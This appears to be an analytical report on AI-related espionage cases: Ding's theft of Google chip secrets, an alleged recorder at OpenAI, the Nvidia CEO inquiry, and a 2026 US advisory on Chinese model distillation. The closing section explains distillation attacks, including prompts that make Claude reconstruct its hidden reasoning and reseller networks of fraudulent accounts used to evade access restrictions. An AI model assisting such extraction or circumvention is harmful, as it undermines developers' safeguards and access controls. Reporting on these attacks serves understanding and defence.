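Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he copied their contents into new files and uploaded these to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Jurors had to study just over 100 of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

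Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three concerned the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs. Two concerned the machines and software that make thousands of purchased graphics processors work together. The other two concerned a network card that moves data quickly between computers. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). American competitors could therefore have profited from the blueprints too.

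None of the categories covered model weights or training methods. Someone with every file could not have run Gemini, Google's main AI model, but would have had detailed designs for the kind of computer that trains such models. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the TPU technology the part of Google that is "genuinely difficult to replicate". That is fair, but a rival would also need a factory capable of making the chips. The designs for managing graphics processors would be easier to use, at least for a company that already had the processors.

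### Two start-ups and a late discovery

In June 2022, less than a month after the uploads began, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. The pay was about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent that winter in China, where, prosecutors said, he helped Rongshu look for investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to make software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

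In November 2023 Ding gave MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, a 7 per cent stake in Zhisuan in return for investment. At the programme's event in Beijing, he claimed on a slide that fewer than ten people in the world had built or could build such a system, according to The Wire China. A Zhisuan document from the same week mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

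Google caught Ding only after he uploaded more files on 2 December, this time from China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but didn't mention the earlier files. Less than a week later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Google searched his network history only after learning on 29 December that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

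RAND would class a lone insider like Ding as an OC3 attacker, far less capable than a state operation. Google had badges, cameras and software that logged transfers, and its records contained evidence against him for more than a year and a half. Google didn't recognise what those records meant until it had another reason to suspect him.

### Theft and economic espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding with two offences, both created by the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Each requires a trade secret, which American law defines as information that has economic value because others don't know it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The offences differ mainly in whom the thief means to benefit.

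| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Intended benefit | Economic benefit to anyone except the owner | The thief intends or knows that a foreign government, or a body or agent of one, will benefit |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not required |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Authorities arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). The February 2025 indictment raised the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each per category of secrets.

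Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, reasoning, Courthouse News reported, that the law does not require contact with a government, despite the word "espionage" in its title. Prosecutors also do not have to show that a government received anything. An engineer acting alone can therefore commit economic espionage, so the number of convictions is a poor guide to how many operations foreign intelligence services run.

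### Did Ding mean to help the Chinese state?

Chhabria doubted the espionage counts from the start. When he allowed them to go ahead in June 2025, he wrote that the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024).

Prosecutors relied mainly on documents from late 2023. In a presentation for investors, Ding cited Chinese government policies that encouraged companies to develop AI and computing infrastructure. He also prepared an application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that his product would help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". An internal memo showed that Zhisuan intended to sell to government agencies and universities. In its announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the Department of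 Justice also pointed to two state-controlled entities that Ding had meant to help.

The presentation is weak evidence, since founders in many countries mention government priorities when they want money. The application and the memo are stronger evidence because they concern direct dealings with the state. But even these suggest a businessman seeking subsidies and customers as much as someone working for his government.

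The defence argued that Ding had never used the files, which it described as personal notes. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that for months Ding had "intended to do stuff that he never actually did". The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed any secrets on. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

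In June 2026 Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts and refused a new trial. He found strong evidence that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The espionage verdicts failed largely because the thefts in the indictment ended in April 2023, while the evidence about the Chinese government came from September to December. At a hearing in June, prosecutors argued that Ding could have had the whole plan in mind as early as May 2022. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his personal laptop in December 2023, by which time he was seeking government business. Chhabria replied that they had never presented that download to the jury as a theft. Fondo said they could have solved the problem at the trial "with a few sentences".

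Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his order, in which he wrote that the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors could fairly object that a government benefits from buying a good supercomputer, whatever the seller's motive, but they would still have to show that Ding was planning such a sale when he copied the files.

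The acquittal doesn't establish that Ding had no wish to help China. A juror who thought there was a 70 per cent chance that he wanted to would have to acquit, even though an intelligence analyst would call that "likely". Still, the acquittal means that anyone who counted the case as proven economic espionage in February 2026 should have counted it as commercial theft by September, although nobody had discovered anything new about what Ding did.

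An earlier prosecution in the same federal district had stronger evidence. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, an engineer who had contracts to supply state-owned Chinese companies with DuPont's secret process for making a white pigment. But a link to the state doesn't guarantee a conviction. The Justice Department later tried one of the customers, the state-owned Pangang Group, but dropped the charges midway through the trial, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

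Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

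### Five ways to price a secret

The jury didn't have to decide what Google's secrets were worth, only that their secrecy gave them some economic value. The amount matters when a judge passes sentence, or when the owner sues for damages. Courts have five main ways to work it out:

| Method | What the court estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | What a willing buyer would pay for the secret | Companies rarely sell their best secrets, so there are few prices to compare |
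| Development cost | What the owner spent to create it | Costly research can be useless, and a cheap idea can be valuable |
| Owner's lost profit | What the owner would have earned without the theft | Sales can fall for other reasons |
| Thief's unjust gain | The thief's extra profit, or the expense it avoided | The thief may have succeeded without the secret |
| Reasonable royalty | The fee both sides would have agreed for a licence | The owner might never have agreed to one |

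Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner who sues can recover its actual loss plus any unjust gain not already counted in that loss. The court can award a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award a further sum of up to twice the damages as punishment.

Judges disagree about whether a thief should pay for the research it avoided doing. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld $140 million in damages against Tata Consultancy Services on this basis, even though Tata had not used the secrets of the medical software company Epic in a successful competing product. Three years later another appeals court overturned an award of about $285 million in avoided costs to the software company TriZetto, reasoning that TriZetto still had its secrets and could still profit from them. The second decision seems closer to the real harm, since copying a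 file doesn't destroy the owner's investment in it.

In criminal cases, judges consult the US Sentencing Guidelines but don't have to follow them. The guidelines use the actual loss or the loss the thief intended, whichever is greater. For trade secrets, courts can estimate the loss from factors such as the secret's market value, the cost of developing it or how much its value fell. They can use the thief's gain instead only if there was a loss but they can't reasonably determine it.

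A larger loss means a longer recommended sentence. Under the rules in force when Chhabria sentenced Ding, a loss of just over $1.5 million added 16 points to the seriousness of an offence, and a loss of just over $25 million added 22. Knowing or intending that a foreign government would benefit usually added only four points, fewer than a $50,000 loss added, however much the government stood to gain.

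The loss can also be negotiated. Anthony Levandowski, who took files about self-driving cars from Google before he joined Uber, admitted in a plea agreement that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million, according to the Department of Justice. That was the upper limit of one of the guidelines' bands. The judge nevertheless called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". Uber had already settled a related lawsuit in 2018 by giving Waymo, Google's sister company, shares worth about $245 million. The lawsuit covered more secrets than the single document in the plea, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a loss figure in a criminal case may reveal little about what the companies thought was at stake.

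Ding's restitution is no better as a measure of what Google's chip designs are worth. Restitution repays a victim for losses it can prove, which may include the expense of helping prosecutors, so an owner that still has its files and has lost no customers may have very little to claim.

### One invented secret, three prices

Suppose a cloud company spends $40 million developing software that keeps its AI chips busier. An engineer takes the design to a start-up, which uses it for a year and makes $10 million in sales. The cloud company loses one customer, who would have brought in $1 million in profit. Experts agree that a fair licence would have cost 5 per cent of the start-up's sales. In a second version, the engineer keeps the files on a laptop and nobody opens them.

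| Method | Start-up uses the design | Nobody uses the design |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $40 million | $40 million |
| Owner's lost profit | $1 million | none |
| Reasonable royalty | 5% × $10 million = $500,000 | 5% × 0 = none |

When the start-up uses the design, the highest price is 80 times the lowest. The choice of pricing method could also add several years to the engineer's prison sentence. At the time of Ding's sentencing, the guidelines recommended 78 to 97 months for a first offender who caused a loss of $40 million, and 33 to 41 months for a loss of $1 million, before any other adjustment.

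If nobody uses the stolen design, its development cost is still $40 million, but no competitor has gained anything. A judge may still have good reasons to punish the engineer, because the theft created a risk and failed only by chance. A prosecutor could also argue that the engineer intended a large loss. But a newspaper that reported the theft of a "$40 million secret" would badly mislead readers about how much the theft had helped a rival.

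### Why strategic value is missing

The strategic value of stolen research is how much more a rival state can do with it, or how much sooner, than it could have without it. Development cost and the owner's lost profit don't measure this, as the earlier example of the military institute showed, and neither does a royalty based on sales. Unjust gain comes closest because it depends on how much better off the thief is, but a court still has to express it in money. If stolen software let a state get 25 per cent more work out of its AI chips, a court could price the gain as the cost of buying 25 per cent more chips. That would understate the gain to a state that can't buy them because of export controls.

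Courts also deal with provable harm, usually after it has happened, while a state's gain may depend on events several years later, such as whether it obtains enough chips to use the design or finds a better one first. Ding's files may have given China almost nothing, even if they were expensive to create. No evidence at the trial showed that he had passed them to anyone, and his company was only just raising money when the FBI seized his devices. Another copy might exist, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

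American sanctions law puts more weight on national interests. U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) allows the government to punish foreign companies for significant thefts of trade secrets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023) explains that a theft can qualify if it is reasonably likely to significantly threaten the country's security, foreign policy or economy. In October 2026 the State Department used this law's wording when it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

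The sanctions don't contradict the acquittal, because officials don't have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. They need only conclude that the companies knowingly took part in a significant theft or benefited from one, and that the theft met the law's test of harm. That test doesn't measure how much harm a theft did, so one that saved a rival three months could lead to the same sanctions as one that saved it three years.

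## The recording device at OpenAI and the Nvidia inquiry

Two scandals of autumn 2026 concern conversations, which leave fewer traces than the file copying that Google's records showed in Ding's case. Prosecutors accuse a Saudi engineer of hiding a recorder in a meeting room at OpenAI, and Nvidia's board is investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In both cases, the public evidence is much stronger on what people did than on whether they did it for a state.

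### The recorder behind the television

Abdulrahman Alfozan, 35, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026) reports that he had worked at Meta before that. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September. *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) says that meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and that Alfozan had no authority to attend them.

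An FBI agent set out the bureau's evidence in a sworn affidavit. Office cameras showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including for about four hours on the 28th, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026). Some weeks earlier, he had allegedly asked OpenAI's internal AI assistant where the company met outside partners. Someone also used a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom prosecutors have not charged, for help building a recorder.

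OpenAI had no camera in the room when the device was planted. It had one there by 5 October, which filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI had found the device five days earlier, so some later reports are wrong to say that this footage shows him planting it.

The same day, he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff found his wallet, identity card and a second recording board inside, and removed the board. After collecting the bag the next day, he sent the company a list of items he said were stolen. The list included cash and headphones but not the board, which suggests he knew the board would be awkward to explain.

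The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Because the charge covers attempts, prosecutors don't have to show that the recorder captured anything. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but couldn't recover or decrypt any of the files.

OpenAI called in the FBI, which it had not done in 2023, and fired Alfozan. It said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover conversations, which a hidden recorder would capture.

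By late November prosecutors were describing a much larger operation. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations. At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many may contain trade secrets. Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content. If this description is accurate, he had probably been recording for longer than the two days the first device was in place without OpenAI noticing.

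### Saudi contacts, tickets and bail

The evidence of a Saudi connection comes mostly from a memo in which prosecutors argued for keeping Alfozan in jail. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. The royal wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" the royal wrote in May, and Alfozan replied "100". He also said he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Focal News adds that he was in touch with the Saudi communications ministry.

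Investigators found a note called "Riyadh tasks" that mentioned finding an apartment, a job for the engineer's wife and a Saudi passport for his son. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, when he was due to start parental leave. After the engineer's arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly booked and paid for his family's flight. ABC News reports that his wife left on a flight paid for by the Saudi government. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, says that lawyers for both sides agree she left before the flight the government had bought.

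The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover Alfozan's bail, whatever the amount. Judge Alex Tse said the offer "seems like a blank check". On 19 October he ordered Alfozan held, finding a "significant" risk that Alfozan wouldn't appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). His lawyer, David Rizk, asked for his release, arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the request wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

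Tse agreed to release him on 24 November on a $1 million bond and with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." He was deciding on bail with the evidence then before him, so his remark doesn't clear Alfozan of spying.

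The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release and described the recordings in their motion. Recordings that may contain trade secrets are hard to reconcile with the admission Rizk had quoted days earlier. Investigators may have found the recordings in between, or the two sides may disagree about what counts as evidence of theft. Rizk says his client has followed the conditions of his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the court would hear the motion on 3 December.

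### What would prove work for a state

A jury could convict Alfozan of everything in the complaint without deciding whether he worked for Saudi Arabia. To prove he was an unregistered foreign agent, prosecutors would have to show he had agreed to act under the direction or control of the Saudi government or one of its officials. Economic espionage doesn't require such direction, but Ding's acquittal shows that prosecutors would have to prove that any plan to benefit the Saudi government existed when the recordings were made.

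In 2022 a jury in the same federal district convicted a former Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors showed that he had looked up information about users who interested Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi official had given him money and a luxury watch. Prosecutors have not announced evidence of a similar exchange in Alfozan's case.

At least four explanations fit the allegations:

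| Why he might have recorded meetings | What already fits | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi officials asked him to | Messages from the royal, contact with a ministry | Instructions, payments or recordings sent to them |
| He wanted material for a job in Saudi Arabia | The job talks and the "Riyadh tasks" note | Unsent recordings and plans to use them at work |
| He hoped to make money from inside information | His unvested stock and a reported role in venture capital | Trades or investment notes that match the recordings |
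| He was worried about his own position or curious | He had no access to the meetings | Transcripts chosen for talk about his team or colleagues |

The difference between the first two explanations matters to OpenAI. If officials asked for the recordings, they may have asked other employees too, whereas an engineer who collected material for his next job is mainly a problem for the company that employs him. The transcripts may be the best evidence, because Alfozan allegedly sorted them by content, and his categories could show what he was looking for.

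Saudi Arabia's help after the arrest is much less informative about whether Alfozan was a spy, because its government has also helped citizens whom nobody suspected of spying. In 2016 police in Portland, Oregon, arrested Abdulrahman Sameer Noorah, a Saudi student, over a hit-and-run that killed a teenager. The Saudi consulate put up $100,000 for his bail, and he removed his ankle monitor and disappeared two weeks before his trial. That case does support the prosecutors' fear that Alfozan might flee.

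Suppose 300 of 1,000 engineers in his position were Saudi agents, and that Saudi officials would offer bail and tickets to 95 per cent of the agents and 80 per cent of the others. The offer would then go to 285 agents and 560 others, so it would raise the chance that an engineer was an agent only from 30 to 34 per cent. A message requesting recordings would be far stronger evidence. If investigators would find one on the phones of 40 per cent of agents and 1 per cent of the others, finding one would raise the chance from 30 to 94 per cent.

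### The inquiry into Nvidia's chief executive

The Nvidia affair began with a report in *The New York Times* in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Nvidia's probe into CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the newspaper linked Jensen Huang to Alice Huang (no relation), a Chinese businesswoman and former executive at the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. The press reported that American authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. An asset is anyone who helps an intelligence service, from a trained agent to an acquaintance who passes on gossip.

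On 8 November Nvidia's board said it would investigate reports that Jensen Huang was the "target of a foreign intelligence effort", according to Scripps News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). International Business Times' *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Probe Into Jensen Huang After Affair Admission* (2026) reports that Huang admitted an affair and promised to cooperate. Two days later the independent directors named Joon H. Kim to investigate. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Names Investigators as Lawmakers Question Huang's Contacts* (2026) adds that the board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets or national security, and that the chairs of House committees proposed a briefing for 18 November.

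The board thus gave its view of the damage before its investigators had started work. YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) questions the inquiry's independence for this reason and because the new chair, Harvey Jones, sits on the committees that handle investigations. It reports that the board accepted Huang's resignation. As of 14 November, the board was still investigating.

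His departure is weak evidence of espionage. A board could reasonably part with a chief executive over an undisclosed relationship with someone from a customer, even if no intelligence service was involved.

Megaspeed's business suggests that someone close to Nvidia's chief executive might have wanted chips more than secrets, since the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate acquired $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. The US Commerce Department began investigating after inspectors found sealed equipment at Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia, which suggested that somebody meant to ship it elsewhere. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and networking, $4.8 billion buys 120,000 chips. If even a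 tenth of those reached China, they could be worth more to a Chinese laboratory than anything a chief executive might have revealed about next year's products.

Alice Huang may also have worked for an intelligence service from the start, or had a genuine relationship and later answered questions from officials in Beijing, or the American authorities may be wrong about her. Her contacts with Chinese officials, especially any that began before she met Jensen Huang, and the subjects she raised with him would help investigators decide among these explanations. Questions about unreleased chip designs would suggest spying, while requests for faster deliveries would suggest a commercial motive. Nvidia's records should show whether he intervened in sales to Megaspeed.

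### Grading the evidence

Many Western military and police services grade intelligence using a method often called the Admiralty system. Analysts rate the reliability of the source with a letter from A to F and the credibility of the information with a number from 1 to 6. They keep the two ratings separate because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour and an unreliable one can be right. An F or a 6 means that the analyst can't judge, not that they think the report is false.

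The recorder is excellent evidence that somebody bugged the room, but it doesn't show who did it or why. A court filing gives details that the defence can challenge, though prosecutors choose what to include. An FBI agent's affidavit is sworn, while a motion or detention memo is a lawyer's argument.

Official statements are less useful when they go beyond the charge. When Alfozan's arrest was announced, the director of national intelligence spoke of protecting intellectual property from "foreign threats", although prosecutors had charged Alfozan only with interception. Anonymous sources are the hardest to assess. A newspaper may know who they are and have seen documents, but readers can't check either.

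| Claim | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody hid a recorder at OpenAI | The device itself | Very strong |
| Alfozan put it there | Affidavit: footage, computer records, second board | Strong, but not yet tested at trial |
| He recorded dozens of meetings | Prosecutors' motion describing the files | Fairly strong if the description is accurate |
| He worked for Saudi Arabia | Filings: messages, tickets, bail offer | Weak |
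| Jensen Huang had the affair | His own admission | Very strong |
| Alice Huang was a Chinese asset | Press reports of an official conclusion | Impossible to judge from outside |
| Nvidia's secrets reached China | None | No public support |

The case against Alfozan is therefore better documented than the Nvidia affair, even though the latter involves a more explicit accusation of foreign spying. Most reports about Nvidia rely on one newspaper investigation and the board's statements, so the amount of coverage adds little evidence.

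EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Board Opens Investigation Into Reports of Foreign Intelligence Targeting Jensen Huang* (2026) describes an interview in which Aliia Roza explained how agents research a target and win trust, which she says she was trained to do. Even if her account of her training is true, the interview adds no evidence about what Alice Huang did.

### Foreign-born staff

Cases like these strengthen calls to restrict foreign nationals' access to AI research, and there is a serious argument for doing so. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Authoritarian governments can threaten an expert's relatives at home or offer the expert a prestigious job there. A thief who can leave for a country that won't extradite him also has less to fear from American courts. Ding and Alfozan both had one-way tickets out of the United States when the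 FBI acted.

But American AI depends heavily on foreigners. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38 per cent of leading researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. The National Foundation for American Policy, which favours immigration, found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of the 43 most promising American AI companies. A laboratory with a strict rule on nationality would therefore lose many of the people whose ideas it is trying to protect.

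Excluding foreign nationals would also be a poor way to find spies. A hypothetical laboratory might have 3,000 employees, of whom 1,200 are foreign nationals and three are spies. Even if all three spies were foreign, only one foreign employee in 400 would be a spy, and excluding the whole group would remove 1,197 people who are not spies.

Suppose instead that the laboratory looks at employees who repeatedly linger near rooms they aren't allowed to use. If two of the spies and one in every 100 honest employees do this, investigators would have to check about 32 people, of whom two, or one in 16, would be spies. They wouldn't need to consider anyone's nationality. These numbers are invented, but rare spies are hard to find in any large group without more specific information.

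OpenAI's cameras had recorded Alfozan near the conference room on ten days, and he had allegedly asked the company's internal assistant about meeting rooms. Better alarms for such behavior might also have exposed an American employee who did the same. A nationality rule for research staff would not have helped Nvidia, where the alleged target was its chief executive, an American citizen.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that behaviour reveals a spy only after the spying has begun, and that a compact idea may already have been stolen by then. This is a good reason to check everyone with access to the most valuable secrets, including their foreign contacts and debts, but a weaker reason to exclude people by birthplace, because foreign services also recruit Americans. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies in American history, were both born in the United States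 and sold secrets to Moscow.

### The China Initiative's record

The Justice Department's China Initiative shows what can happen when suspicion spreads too widely. *MIT Technology Review* found in December 2021 that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter had been convicted by then. The conviction share somewhat understates the strength of the cases, because some defendants were abroad, beyond the courts' reach.

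Several prosecutions of academics failed. The FBI watched Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years. Prosecutors charged him with concealing ties to a Chinese university but not with spying. His trial ended without a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.

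Other cases held up, including that of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. He tried to obtain jet engine technology from a GE Aviation employee who was by then cooperating with the FBI. Police arrested him when he travelled to Belgium to meet the employee, and an American jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage. He received 20 years in prison. Prosecutors could identify the officer, his employer, his target and his requests, but had no comparable evidence against the academics.

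The failed cases also affected people who were never charged. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for a study published in 2023, and 72 per cent said they didn't feel safe as researchers. About 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Many who think about leaving will also stay. But a scientist who does move to China brings years of know-how, which is legal and doesn't require copying any files.

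The United States has lost an important scientist this way before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of communist ties. Nobody proved that he had spied. After five years under partial house arrest, he went to China and led the development of its missiles. Stealing his papers probably would not have given China someone who could lead that work.

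## Copying models through their outputs: the 2026 US advisory

A rival can also obtain some of an American model's abilities without hiring anyone who worked on it, by training its own model on the American model's answers, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of building their AI programmes around distillation. There is much stronger evidence that the companies did this than of how much it helped them.

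### What a model's answers carry

Suppose a developer wants to make its model better at repairing software. It collects many faulty programs, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and keeps the repairs that work. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict the teacher's answers piece by piece, adjusting the student's weights whenever a prediction is off. Developers call this training supervised fine-tuning. After enough examples, the student starts to repair programs it has never seen much as the teacher would.

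In the strict sense of distillation, the student model learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Nathan Lambert, who works on the openly published Olmo models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies don't reveal these probabilities to customers, so an outsider has only the finished text to work with.

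The most useful text for copying a model is often the reasoning it writes before its answer. American companies usually hide this reasoning, so copiers try to get the model to write it out again. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. Copiers can also use the model to create exercises for their own model or grade its work.

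Copying a model through its outputs doesn't give the copier the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in size and design. The copier also doesn't learn how the teacher's developers trained it or which experiments failed, and it can't query a model that the laboratory hasn't released. When a better model comes out, the copier has to start collecting outputs again. Anthropic saw MiniMax, a Chinese company, redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

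### Accounts and exchanges

OpenAI complained first, in a letter of 12 February 2026 to the House committee on competition with China. According to The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. The quoted passages don't give the number of accounts or outputs involved.

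Anthropic published figures eleven days later. It had counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies with high confidence:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence particular to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers acceptable to Chinese censors | Request data led to specific researchers |
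| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Timing matched its published product plans |

In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about a larger campaign. The company said operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 640,000 a day.

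Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers that run networks of false accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the copiers' requests by patterns, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and by technical traces such as network addresses. Outsiders can't check how well this worked because Anthropic hasn't released the records. The company also has a commercial interest. Still, request data that leads to named researchers is good evidence of who sent the requests. OpenAI accused DeepSeek separately, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own systems.

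The counts are much less informative about what the companies gained, because an exchange can be a one-line grade or several thousand words of working code.

### Six companies and a "likely"

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency that helps protect American networks and infrastructure, published a cybersecurity advisory on distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

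The agencies added that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used the intelligence community's scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. A government that knows what its companies are doing hasn't necessarily ordered, paid for or even encouraged it, so awareness alone doesn't make the campaigns state-backed by interface's definition. By September 2026 Chinese officials could also have learned of the accusations from public sources, since Anthropic had published its own in February. It would be more revealing if they had known in late 2024, but the agencies didn't say when the government became aware.

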